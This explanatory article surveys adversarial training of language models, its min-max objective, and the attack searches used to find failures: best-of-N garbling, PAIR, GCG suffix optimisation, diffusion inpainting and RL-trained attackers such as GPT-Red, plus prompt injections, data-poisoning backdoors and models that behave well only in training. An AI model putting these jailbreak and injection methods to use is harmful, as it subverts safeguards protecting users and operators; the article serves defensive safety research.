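# Adversarial training of language models on harmful inputs: how the search for failures works and what it misses

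## What is adversarial training, and what is it meant to prevent?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train it to behave well on those inputs, and usually repeat the two steps many times. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Chatbot developers now use it mostly to prevent harmful output, such as instructions for committing a crime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training a "standard but flawed defense".

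### Tokens, refusals and judges

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a token embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, and these intermediate results are called the model's hidden activations, or latents. The last layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software draws the next token of the answer at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another, so each prompt has some *probability* of getting a harmful answer.

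The layers' output depends on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue almost any text, including text that no company wants to publish. Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on chosen examples. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes two common kinds of fine-tuning. Instruction tuning uses tasks that come with written instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes the model towards outputs that people preferred. After such tuning, a model answers most questions and declines to help with harmful ones, which is called refusal. Declining harmless questions as well, such as how to kill a frozen computer program,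 is called over-refusal.

A judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. Carlini and colleagues checked whether the output contained any word from a list of toxic words, a test they describe as extremely simplistic. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, instead paid people to read and label every example. Most current work relies on an automated judge that gives each answer a score. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that the judge classifies as harmful. Researchers use judges to measure defences as well as attacks, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out, so a judge that misses harmful answers makes every defence look better than it is.

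### The objective

The goal of adversarial training fits on one line. In slightly simplified notation, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write it like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} P_{\theta}(\text{harmful answer} \mid x')\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, and $A(x)$ is the set of permitted rewrites, which are all the prompts an attacker could make by rephrasing $x$ or adding text at the end while still asking for the same thing. The maximum selects the rewrite $x'$ that is most likely to get a harmful answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst cases over a collection $D$ of harmful requests. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that average as small as possible.

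A toy example shows why the maximum matters. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel, and the chatbot's only rule is not to reveal the murderer. The request $x$ is "Who did it?", and it has only three possible rewrites. The numbers are invented.

| Rewrite | Share of users who send it | Chance of a spoiler at first | After more training on typical questions | After one round of adversarial training |
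|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please tell me who did it." | 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| The same question in Welsh | 0.9% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| "Write the murderer's signed confession." | 0.1% | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| Average over users | | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Worst case | | 70% | 70% | 4% |

The publisher would get the lowest average by training on typical questions, which cuts spoilers to about a fifth, but anyone who knows the confession trick would still get the murderer's name 70% of the time. Adversarial training targets the confession prompt instead. It barely changes the average but lowers the worst case from 70% to 4%. The worst rewrite is now the Welsh one, so the next round would target that. If the collection had included a second forbidden question whose worst rewrite succeeded 10% of the time, the objective would have started at 40%, the mean of 70% and 10%.

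Each round therefore has an inner search, which looks for a bad prompt, and an outer update, which changes the weights. In practice, $A(x)$ has too many members to try them all, so the inner search returns the worst prompt it finds. A search over the text of the prompt is called an input-space attack.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero under this formula. Ziegler and colleagues address this by defining the problem with a second term, which measures how well the system does its ordinary job. Any serious version of adversarial training needs a similar term to discourage over-refusal.

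### Where the method comes from

Adversarial training was tried on image classifiers before it was used on chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier label it wrongly. They named such pictures adversarial examples. They also tried mixing them into the training data, but each one took so much computation to find that the idea was hard to test properly.

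A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a cheap recipe. Much of what a neural network does is close to adding up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Shift every one of $n$ pixels by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, always in the direction that hurts, and the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single pixel changes visibly. With thousands of pixels the total is large anyway. The recipe, the fast gradient sign method, finds the harmful direction for all the pixels in one calculation:

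$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ measures the network's error on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. Its gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the error, and $\eta$ is the resulting change to the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean images and to freshly attacked ones. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks with random noise of the same size. These networks still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, depending on the type of noise, because random changes mostly cancel out. The benefit therefore came from searching for inputs the network gets wrong, rather than from training on noisy inputs in general.

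The min-max form arrived with Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their version is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is again the error and $S$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$. In their experiments $S$ let every pixel move by no more than a fixed small amount. Writing $S$ down exactly brings a real reward: if the error is small for *every* change in $S$, then no attack within those limits can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

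That guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the maximum. Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that it did, but no proof. Their search took many small steps to increase the error, returning to the allowed set whenever a step left it. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same picture, it kept ending at nearly the same error, with no outliers. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, the trained networks correctly labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of the pictures in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. So even on images, with a precisely bounded attacker and a search that seemed to work, the method left more than half the photographs open to attack.

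### What changes when the input is text

Gradient methods make small numerical changes to an input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Tokens are discrete, with none a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so most small changes to a prompt don't correspond to any text. Carlini and colleagues identify this as a basic obstacle to attacking language models with ordinary gradient methods. Some researchers search among real tokens anyway. Others train against small changes to the token embeddings (embedding-space adversarial training) or the hidden activations (latent adversarial training), which don't have to correspond to real text.

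Losing the small neighbourhood is probably the more serious problem. An attacked photograph looks like the original, but a rewritten request may share no words with the one it replaces. According to Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, a model may withstand an elaborately optimised attack and then comply when the request is translated into another language or put in the past tense. Ziegler and colleagues let their attackers use any text, because they aim to avoid every feasible failure. But then nobody can write down $A(x)$ as Mądry and colleagues wrote down $S$. A promise of safety against everything in the set is strong when the set is a small box around a picture, but for text it is hard even to say what the promise covers.

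The goal of adversarial training also differs between image classifiers and language models. An image classifier should keep its label under attack. An altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so the right answer is known in advance. A language model, as Hu and colleagues point out, should give a safe output whatever the prompt, and many different answers meet that standard. The model can refuse, explain why the request is a bad idea, or offer something harmless instead. Researchers differ slightly on how closely an adversarial prompt must be tied to an original request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues require the rewritten prompt to preserve the original's harmful intent. Hu and colleagues care much less about where a prompt came from. They start from the harmful answer and look for prompts likely to lead to it. Neither approach has a correct label to compare the output with,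 so the judge has a large role in work on text and hardly any in work on images.

### Malicious users, and failures without an attacker

One of the two reasons Carlini and colleagues give for studying adversarial inputs is that people attack real systems. The attacker may be a user who wants something the developer has forbidden. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. In an early ChatGPT jailbreak, the user posed as a researcher on the harms of language models who needed test cases of things a model should not say. The attacker can also be a third party who hides instructions in an email that the model will read for an honest user. Jailbreaks are not rare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial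 AI systems.

The other reason applies even without an attacker. Engineers want to know how a self-driving car handles the worst possible road situation even if they expect nobody to create it deliberately. Ziegler and colleagues, then at the research organisation Redwood Research, built their project around this concern. Their goal, which they call high-stakes reliability, is to avoid even a single catastrophic failure while the system is in use. They note that people might closely check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while a deployed system could produce hundreds of millions. If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, reviewers who read 30,000 of them have about a 3% chance of seeing it, but 300 million outputs would contain it about 300 times. Developers therefore have to search for such failures instead of waiting for them to appear.

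*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a more speculative risk, that a model might learn to appear well behaved because it is in training, so that training leaves its real aims unchanged. Good behaviour on ordinary training inputs would then be weak evidence of those aims. One proposed remedy is an adversary that searches for inputs on which such a model would misbehave.

The two purposes often lead to the same experiments, but they set different standards of success. Training helps against attackers if it makes attacks take more effort. If a jailbreak that took ten minutes now takes ten hours, many people will give up, and the *Singapore Consensus* credits developers with having greatly increased the effort that attacks require. For a failure that ordinary use can trigger, success depends on whether the failure is still in the model. The hours a tester needed to find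 it are at best indirect evidence of how rare it is.

A backdoor, or trojan, is a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The usual way to create one is to tamper with the training data. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight backdoors in a text classifier by mislabelling eight training examples and repeating each 250 times in the training set. Whoever plants a backdoor can use it later, but other users might also set it off by accident, since almost any feature can serve as a trigger.

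Security specialists classify jailbreaks and backdoors separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) drew up for the US standards agency NIST, puts backdoor poisoning and direct prompting attacks in different categories, because backdoor poisoning corrupts the model while it is being made, whereas direct prompting manipulates the finished product. Casper and colleagues group them together as failures that a developer can easily miss before release. They also look alike to a developer who has only the finished model, some prompts and a judge. The min-max objective covers any permitted prompt that leads to a harmful answer, however the failure got into the model. In the detective-novel table, a backdoor would be a fourth row, for a prompt containing one odd phrase that no ordinary user ever sends, with a 100% chance of a spoiler. The maximum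 covers that row too, and training can remove the failure like any other if the search finds the phrase.

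## How does the search find inputs that elicit harmful outputs?

Almost every search for harmful outputs repeats the same loop. It generates candidate prompts, runs them through the target model, ranks the results by score, and uses the best candidates to guide the next round of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes this loop as the common structure behind most attacks that adapt to a defence, whether the prompts come from people, another language model or calculations on the target's weights.

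The searches need different amounts of access to the target model. White-box access means having the model's weights, which lets the searcher compute gradients. With black-box access, the searcher can only send prompts and see the output, which may be the probability of each possible next token or just the finished text. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually gets only the text. Developers have white-box access to their own models and can run any search in the table, so their choice depends on the resources each search takes and which failures it finds.

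| Search | What proposes the prompts | What score guides it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | People | Their own reading of the replies | Text replies |
| Generated test cases | A language model | None at first; a judge picks out the failures | Text replies |
| Best-of-N | A program that garbles the request at random | None; a judge stops the search at the first success | Text replies |
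| PAIR | A language model that revises its own attempts | A judge's verdict and the failed reply | Text replies |
| GCG | A shortlist of tokens computed from gradients | The probability of an agreeing opening | Weights |
| Diffusion inpainting | A model that fills in the prompt for a given answer | None; a judge picks out the failures | None to write the prompts, text replies to test them |
| Trained attacker | A language model trained on its own successes | A judge's score, used as a reward | Text replies, sometimes token probabilities |

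### People

In human red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, and they need only a chat window to do it. They read each reply, guess why the model refused, and try something else. Their main strength is that they can invent new kinds of situations as well as new wordings.

Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every one of a selected set of scenarios and defences. An automated search, which kept a pool of prompts and had a language model suggest changes to the best of them, succeeded in 69% of the same set. Because this compares the combined results of a crowd with those of one program, it doesn't show that a typical participant would have beaten the program.

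Finding these inputs by hand is slow and expensive. Ziegler and colleagues gave their human attackers a software tool to speed them up, and other researchers set out to automate the search.

### Questions written by a language model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another and looked for offensive replies. The target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model judged the replies. The researchers tried four ways of producing questions.

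The simplest search method in "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" was sampling. Gopher was given the beginning of a numbered "List of questions to ask someone" and continued it until there were half a million different questions. The chatbot being tested gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them (3.7%). Gopher was not prompted to write provocative questions, so these failures might also occur in ordinary conversation.

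For few-shot generation, they inserted five of the earlier questions into the list so that Gopher would write similar ones. They chose the five at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ is 0.1. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.1. For supervised learning, they trained Gopher on the earlier questions that had drawn offensive replies. The resulting questions drew offensive replies about as often as those from few-shot generation, but were less varied.

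The fourth way was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes questions, the judge scores the replies, and training makes the high-scoring questions more likely. This got offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But training favored one successful idea so heavily that 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

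Perez and colleagues could limit this with a penalty for drifting too far from the original Gopher. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human attackers, and about as good at drawing offensive replies. The success rate alone is a poor guide for adversarial training, because a thousand questions about invisibility show the developer roughly one kind of failure.

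The human attackers also asked offensive questions more often than the models did (36% of their questions, compared with 2.3% of the sampled questions and at most 19% of those produced with reinforcement learning). People therefore more often tested how the chatbot responds to a rude user, while the models more often tested whether an innocent question could elicit a harmful reply. A model can also miss failures on topics that were rare in its training text, because it rarely writes about them.

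### Random variation

Best-of-N search sends a model randomly altered versions of a harmful request until a judge finds a harmful reply or the search reaches a limit of $N$ attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) scrambled some of each request's letters, capitalised others at random and altered a few characters, with fresh random changes for each attempt. With a limit of 10,000 attempts per request, they got harmful replies to 89% of their requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models of 2024. When they sent each request once, unaltered, Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of them.

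The arithmetic is that of any repeated gamble. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $\alpha$, then the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

When $\alpha$ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that mislabels one in a thousand harmless replies as harmful will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 attempts, so Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand.

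Some requests are much harder to get through than others, so the success rate over a collection rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for a single request suggests. Hughes and colleagues fitted this rate with a power law, $-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$. They could predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, which matters for extrapolating to a million attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the $N$ attempts differ, since sending the same text 10,000 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt.

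After 500 attempts on three leading models, randomly garbled requests had succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as the same requests sent unchanged. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. Best-of-N tends to find prompts for which a harmful reply is possible but not the most likely outcome, so a developer has to run each prompt repeatedly to learn how often it gets one.

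### Learning from a refusal

Best-of-N uses only the fact that a reply failed, while PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) also uses the reply's content. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) instructed one language model, the attacker, to get a particular harmful output from another, the target. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attempt worked. If it failed, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again.

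If the detective-novel chatbot refuses a direct question because it "can't discuss the ending", the attacker can use that reason to choose the next request, and might ask for something that isn't obviously the ending, such as the murderer's confession.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each with at most three tries, so an attack used no more than 90 queries (prompts sent to the target). They found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. PAIR got harmful replies from Vicuna, an open chatbot of the time, for 88% of 100 requests, and successful attacks took ten queries on average. The success rate was 48% on GPT-4 and zero on Claude 2. The prompts are readable enough that a human attacker could have written them, and they rely on persuasion, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. They often work on other models too.

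PAIR depends heavily on its judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority opinion of three experts on 100 examples. The judge they chose wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless cases, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. That is a cautious choice for reporting a success rate, but a developer using it to collect failures for training would discard almost half of them.

### Searching token by token with gradients

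Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) works on the tokens directly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the harmful request unchanged and added a 20-token suffix. The search changes the suffix one token at a time, and the finished suffix rarely makes sense to a person.

A yes-or-no judge would be of little use here. At the start every suffix gets a refusal, so all of them would score zero and the search would have no direction. GCG instead needs a number that can improve a little at a time. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the reply begins with an agreement that repeats the request. For the detective-novel chatbot this might be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". The search minimises

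$$L = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so once it has agreed to a request, the most likely continuation should be the answer. Zou and colleagues considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would be too specific, because many different answers would work and each fits only one request. "Sure" alone would be too loose, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke could also produce it.

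Each step of the search then goes like this:

1. **Gradient.** The software represents each token of the suffix as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the rest. The gradient of $L$ with respect to these entries estimates how much each possible replacement would raise or lower the loss.
2. **Shortlist.** For each of the 20 positions, the search keeps the 256 replacements with the best estimates.
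3. **Batch test.** It draws 512 replacements at random from the shortlist, makes a new suffix with each, and runs the model to measure the true loss of all 512.
4. **Swap.** It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of each swap's effect. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. They are still good enough to produce a shortlist of 256 swaps per position, or 20 × 256 = 5,120 in total. The search then measures the effect of 512 of these exactly, or one in 1,250 of all possible swaps.

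Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so a single suffix took 500 × 512 = 256,000 tests. Testing every swap at every step would have taken 320 million, which is still a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. PAIR uses at most 90 queries, so GCG's 256,000 tests are nearly 3,000 times as many. However, a GCG test takes less compute than a PAIR query because it only involves calculating the probability of a reply's opening, not generating a reply.

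How the search shortlists replacements affects how often it succeeds. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical to GCG but picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. When the task was to make Llama 2, an open model from Meta, produce an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded 3% of the time and GCG 57%.

Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that works on many requests, by minimizing the total loss over 25 of them. On Llama 2, one such suffix worked for 84% of 100 new requests. Suffixes found on open models also worked on some commercial ones. When the researchers tried several suffixes for each request, GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 86.6% of requests and GPT-4 to 46.9%, but Claude 2 to only 2.1%. Running the search for longer sometimes made a suffix worse on other models, apparently because the suffix had begun to fit quirks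 of the models used in the search.

GCG can therefore find failures that no person would think to look for, but it is less suited to finding the ones that people find easily. When the suffixes didn't work on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part of the prompt, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. The score is also only a proxy for harm, because it measures only how the answer opens. A model may agree and then say nothing harmful, or it may give a harmful answer without the expected opening, and the search isn't guided toward prompts that produce the second kind of answer.

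Later gradient methods try to avoid the hundreds of tests at each step. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) represented each position in the suffix as a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, in proportions that add up to 1. Each step updates all 20 positions at once, multiplying every token's share by $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the gradient for that token and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescaling the shares. With $\eta = 0.1$, the paper's setting, a gradient of −10 makes a token's share about 2.7 times as large before rescaling. The method then rounds each blend to the token with the largest share and keeps the best real suffix found. Rounding can make an attack fail, because a blend may work when none of its tokens does. Biswas and colleagues nevertheless reported more successes than GCG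 on five open models, with less computation.

Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks unreliable in October 2025 and recommended searching over text instead. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new white-box search algorithms, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### Working backwards from a harmful answer

Diffusion inpainting starts with an answer and generates a prompt for it, whereas all the methods so far guess a prompt and check the answer. An ordinary language model is bad at working backward from an answer, because it writes from left to right and learns to predict answers from prompts. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also fill in the prompt that comes before a given answer.

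In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), the search starts with a harmful answer and a blank where the prompt should be. The diffusion model fills in the blank over 64 steps, and the software restores the original answer after each step. The resulting prompt might plausibly come before that answer in the diffusion model's training data. For example, if the answer names the murderer in a detective novel, the prompt might be a quiz question or a request for a plot summary.

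The search doesn't query the target model, so the same prompts can be tried on any model. Its chance of success follows the best-of-N formula, where $\alpha$ is now the share of the diffusion model's prompts that work on the target. There is reason to expect that $\alpha$ is more than negligible, because most language models are trained on much the same internet text, so a prompt that leads to a given answer in one model tends to lead to a similar answer in others.

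In an experiment on 100 harmful requests, inpainting and best-of-N both got at least one harmful reply to every request from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, compared with 70% of requests for GCG and 25% for PAIR. Inpainting had 2,000 prompts to try per request. On ChatGPT-5, set to its minimum amount of reasoning, inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, best-of-N on 13% and GCG on 4%, with 100 prompts per request from each method. GCG was at a disadvantage on ChatGPT-5 because its suffixes came from a search on a Llama model.

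Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of prompt. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model, as GCG and best-of-N prompts mostly do. A data-specific prompt tends to come before harmful text in human writing generally, so many models are likely to respond to it in the same way. Inpainting produces data-specific prompts, which read like ordinary text. Hu and colleagues also measured how similar each method's prompts were to one another, and found that inpainting's were more varied than those from GCG or best-of-N. To collect prompts for adversarial training, they generated 1,000 for each harmful behaviour, tried them on the target model and kept the 16 that worked best.

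The method is limited by the diffusion model's training data. Developers often filter harmful material out of this data, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that the generated prompts may be unreliable for the topics removed. Inpainting is also poorly suited to finding weaknesses unique to one model, because the diffusion model's training text would contain no sign of them.

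### Attackers that train against their targets

Reinforcement learning, the method that produced the many questions about invisibility in 2022, is now central to automated red teaming. The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI built from its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of one of its recent commercial models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

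GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party hides in an email or a web page. In each training exercise, the attacker receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data, and one place where it may write, such as a single search result. It drafts an attack and tries it on the target with a software tool. The tool returns what the target did, often with token probabilities and a judge's feedback, and the attacker can revise its draft or write code that generates variations. It then submits one final attack, which earns no reward if a software check finds that it broke the rules.

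The attacker tries an input, reads the result and revises, as in PAIR but with better tools. Wallace and colleagues compared this method with independent attempts, using an attacker with no special training. Revising found more failures for the same number of queries, and the gap widened as the number increased.

Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-Red to produce jailbreaks. The reward depends on how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red could earn a high reward by writing the harmful material itself and asking the target to translate it, but this wouldn't reveal anything dangerous about the target. They therefore reject such prompts, along with any that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

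Reinforcement learning has trouble getting started when successes are rare. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker to write 16 prompts for each harmful request, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training weight of prompt $i$ in the group is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) If one prompt succeeds and 15 fail, the successful one gets a weight of nearly 4 and each of the others about −0.25, so training pushes strongly towards whatever the successful prompt did. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. Early in Tava's training, only 39% of the groups contained a mixture of successes and failures to learn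 from. By the end it was 89%.

The loss of variety that Perez and colleagues saw also persists in later work. Tava measured variety by how far apart the prompts for the same request were in meaning, as estimated by another model. After 24 training updates, the attackers in three separate runs kept between 61% and 63% of their original variety, while their success rate against the original target rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. The decline in variety wasn't steady, and in two of the runs variety rose before it fell. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) suggests that rewarding success narrows the range of prompts because successful prompts are more alike than the attacker's prompts as a whole. Halving the size of the training steps prevented the narrowing.

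Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that an attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They addressed this by training it against many targets with different weaknesses, which gave it an incentive to probe each one. In a test with nine targets, attacks found on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each target rather than repeating the same attack.

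GPT-Red has also outperformed people on at least one test. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human participants' attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. It succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans had. The test supplied the scenarios, however, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or new classes of attack. GPT-Red also succeeded against a system outside its training. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

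Other automated attackers are designed to be more general. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that takes its goal as an instruction and is meant to work on goals absent from its training. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) searches over strategies instead of individual prompts. An AI coding agent edits a program that generates attacks, reviews how well the attacks worked and which ones failed, and edits the program again. The resulting programs succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best existing method when tested on models not used in the search.

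### Which searches are in use now

OpenAI already uses trained attacker models to develop its commercial models. Earlier versions of GPT-Red have supplied attacks for training since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself supplied them for GPT-5.6. Human red teaming continues alongside these models. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to give human red teamers full details of the defences they face.

GCG, PAIR and best-of-N are now used mainly as standard tests. Hu and colleagues used all three in 2026, together with inpainting, to measure how well their own training had worked. Wallace and colleagues regard token searches like GCG as a complement to trained attackers. Such searches often need the target's weights and many queries, and their results carry over poorly to new models. A trained attacker avoids many of these problems, but it starts from a model that writes fluent text, and it learns only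 from attacks that have succeeded at least once, so it may never find a failure that depends on a meaningless string of tokens.

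## How are the failures it finds trained away?

When the inner search finds a prompt that gets a harmful answer, the outer update changes the model's weights so that the same prompt gets a safe answer. The min-max objective only requires harmful answers to become less likely. It doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so developers supply an example. Each training case usually contains the attack prompt, the harmful answer the attack was meant to produce, and a refusal.

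Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used three open models to write their training examples. Mistral-7B wrote harmful requests, Zephyr-7B answered them, and Llama 2 wrote refusals when instructed to refuse. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead paired every harmful request with the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that."

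### Towards the refusal, away from the harmful answer

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used two losses for each attack prompt $x'$:

$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x')$$

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(\text{harmful answer} \mid x')\big)$$

The toward loss reaches zero when the model's probability of giving the chosen refusal is 1, and the away loss does when its probability of giving that particular harmful answer is 0.

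A single training step on the detective-novel chatbot shows how the toward and away losses work together. Suppose the chatbot has only three possible replies to the confession prompt: it names the murderer (70%), refuses (20%) or changes the subject (10%). The toward loss uses the probability of refusing, so it is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The away loss uses the probability of not naming the murderer, so it is −ln 0.3 = 1.20.

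The model computes these probabilities from a score for each reply, and training moves the scores opposite to the gradient of the loss. For the toward loss, the gradient is −0.80 for refusing, +0.70 for naming the murderer and +0.10 for changing the subject. For the away loss, it is −0.47, +0.70 and −0.23. With a step size of 1, the two losses together raise the score for refusing by 1.27, lower the score for naming the murderer by 1.40 and raise the score for changing the subject by 0.13. The new probabilities come from multiplying each old one by $e$ to the power of the reply's change in score, then rescaling all three to add up to 1.

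| Reply | Before | After a step on the toward loss | After a step on the away loss | After a step on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the murderer | 70% | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Refuses | 20% | 50% | 40% | 71% |
| Changes the subject | 10% | 10% | 16% | 11% |

The away loss on its own also makes changing the subject more likely, because it doesn't specify a replacement for the spoiler. A real update is much smaller, averages over several prompts, and changes the weights rather than changing the scores directly. The probability of a real answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

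Researchers disagree about the best form of the away loss. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the *HarmBench* version above but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, so they minimised $\log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer} \mid x')$ instead. The two versions differ most when the harmful answer is already unlikely. If its probability falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the *HarmBench* loss improves by only 0.0009, while the logarithm improves by 2.3. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering the probability of an answer the model would almost never give, and make the model worse at everything else.

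Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for each loss, beyond which the loss's influence drops to a thousandth. Hu and colleagues later found that removing the cut-offs made their models more robust. The *HarmBench* version failed for Xhonneux and colleagues but worked well for Sheshadri and colleagues, so the failure may have depended on other settings that Xhonneux and colleagues used.

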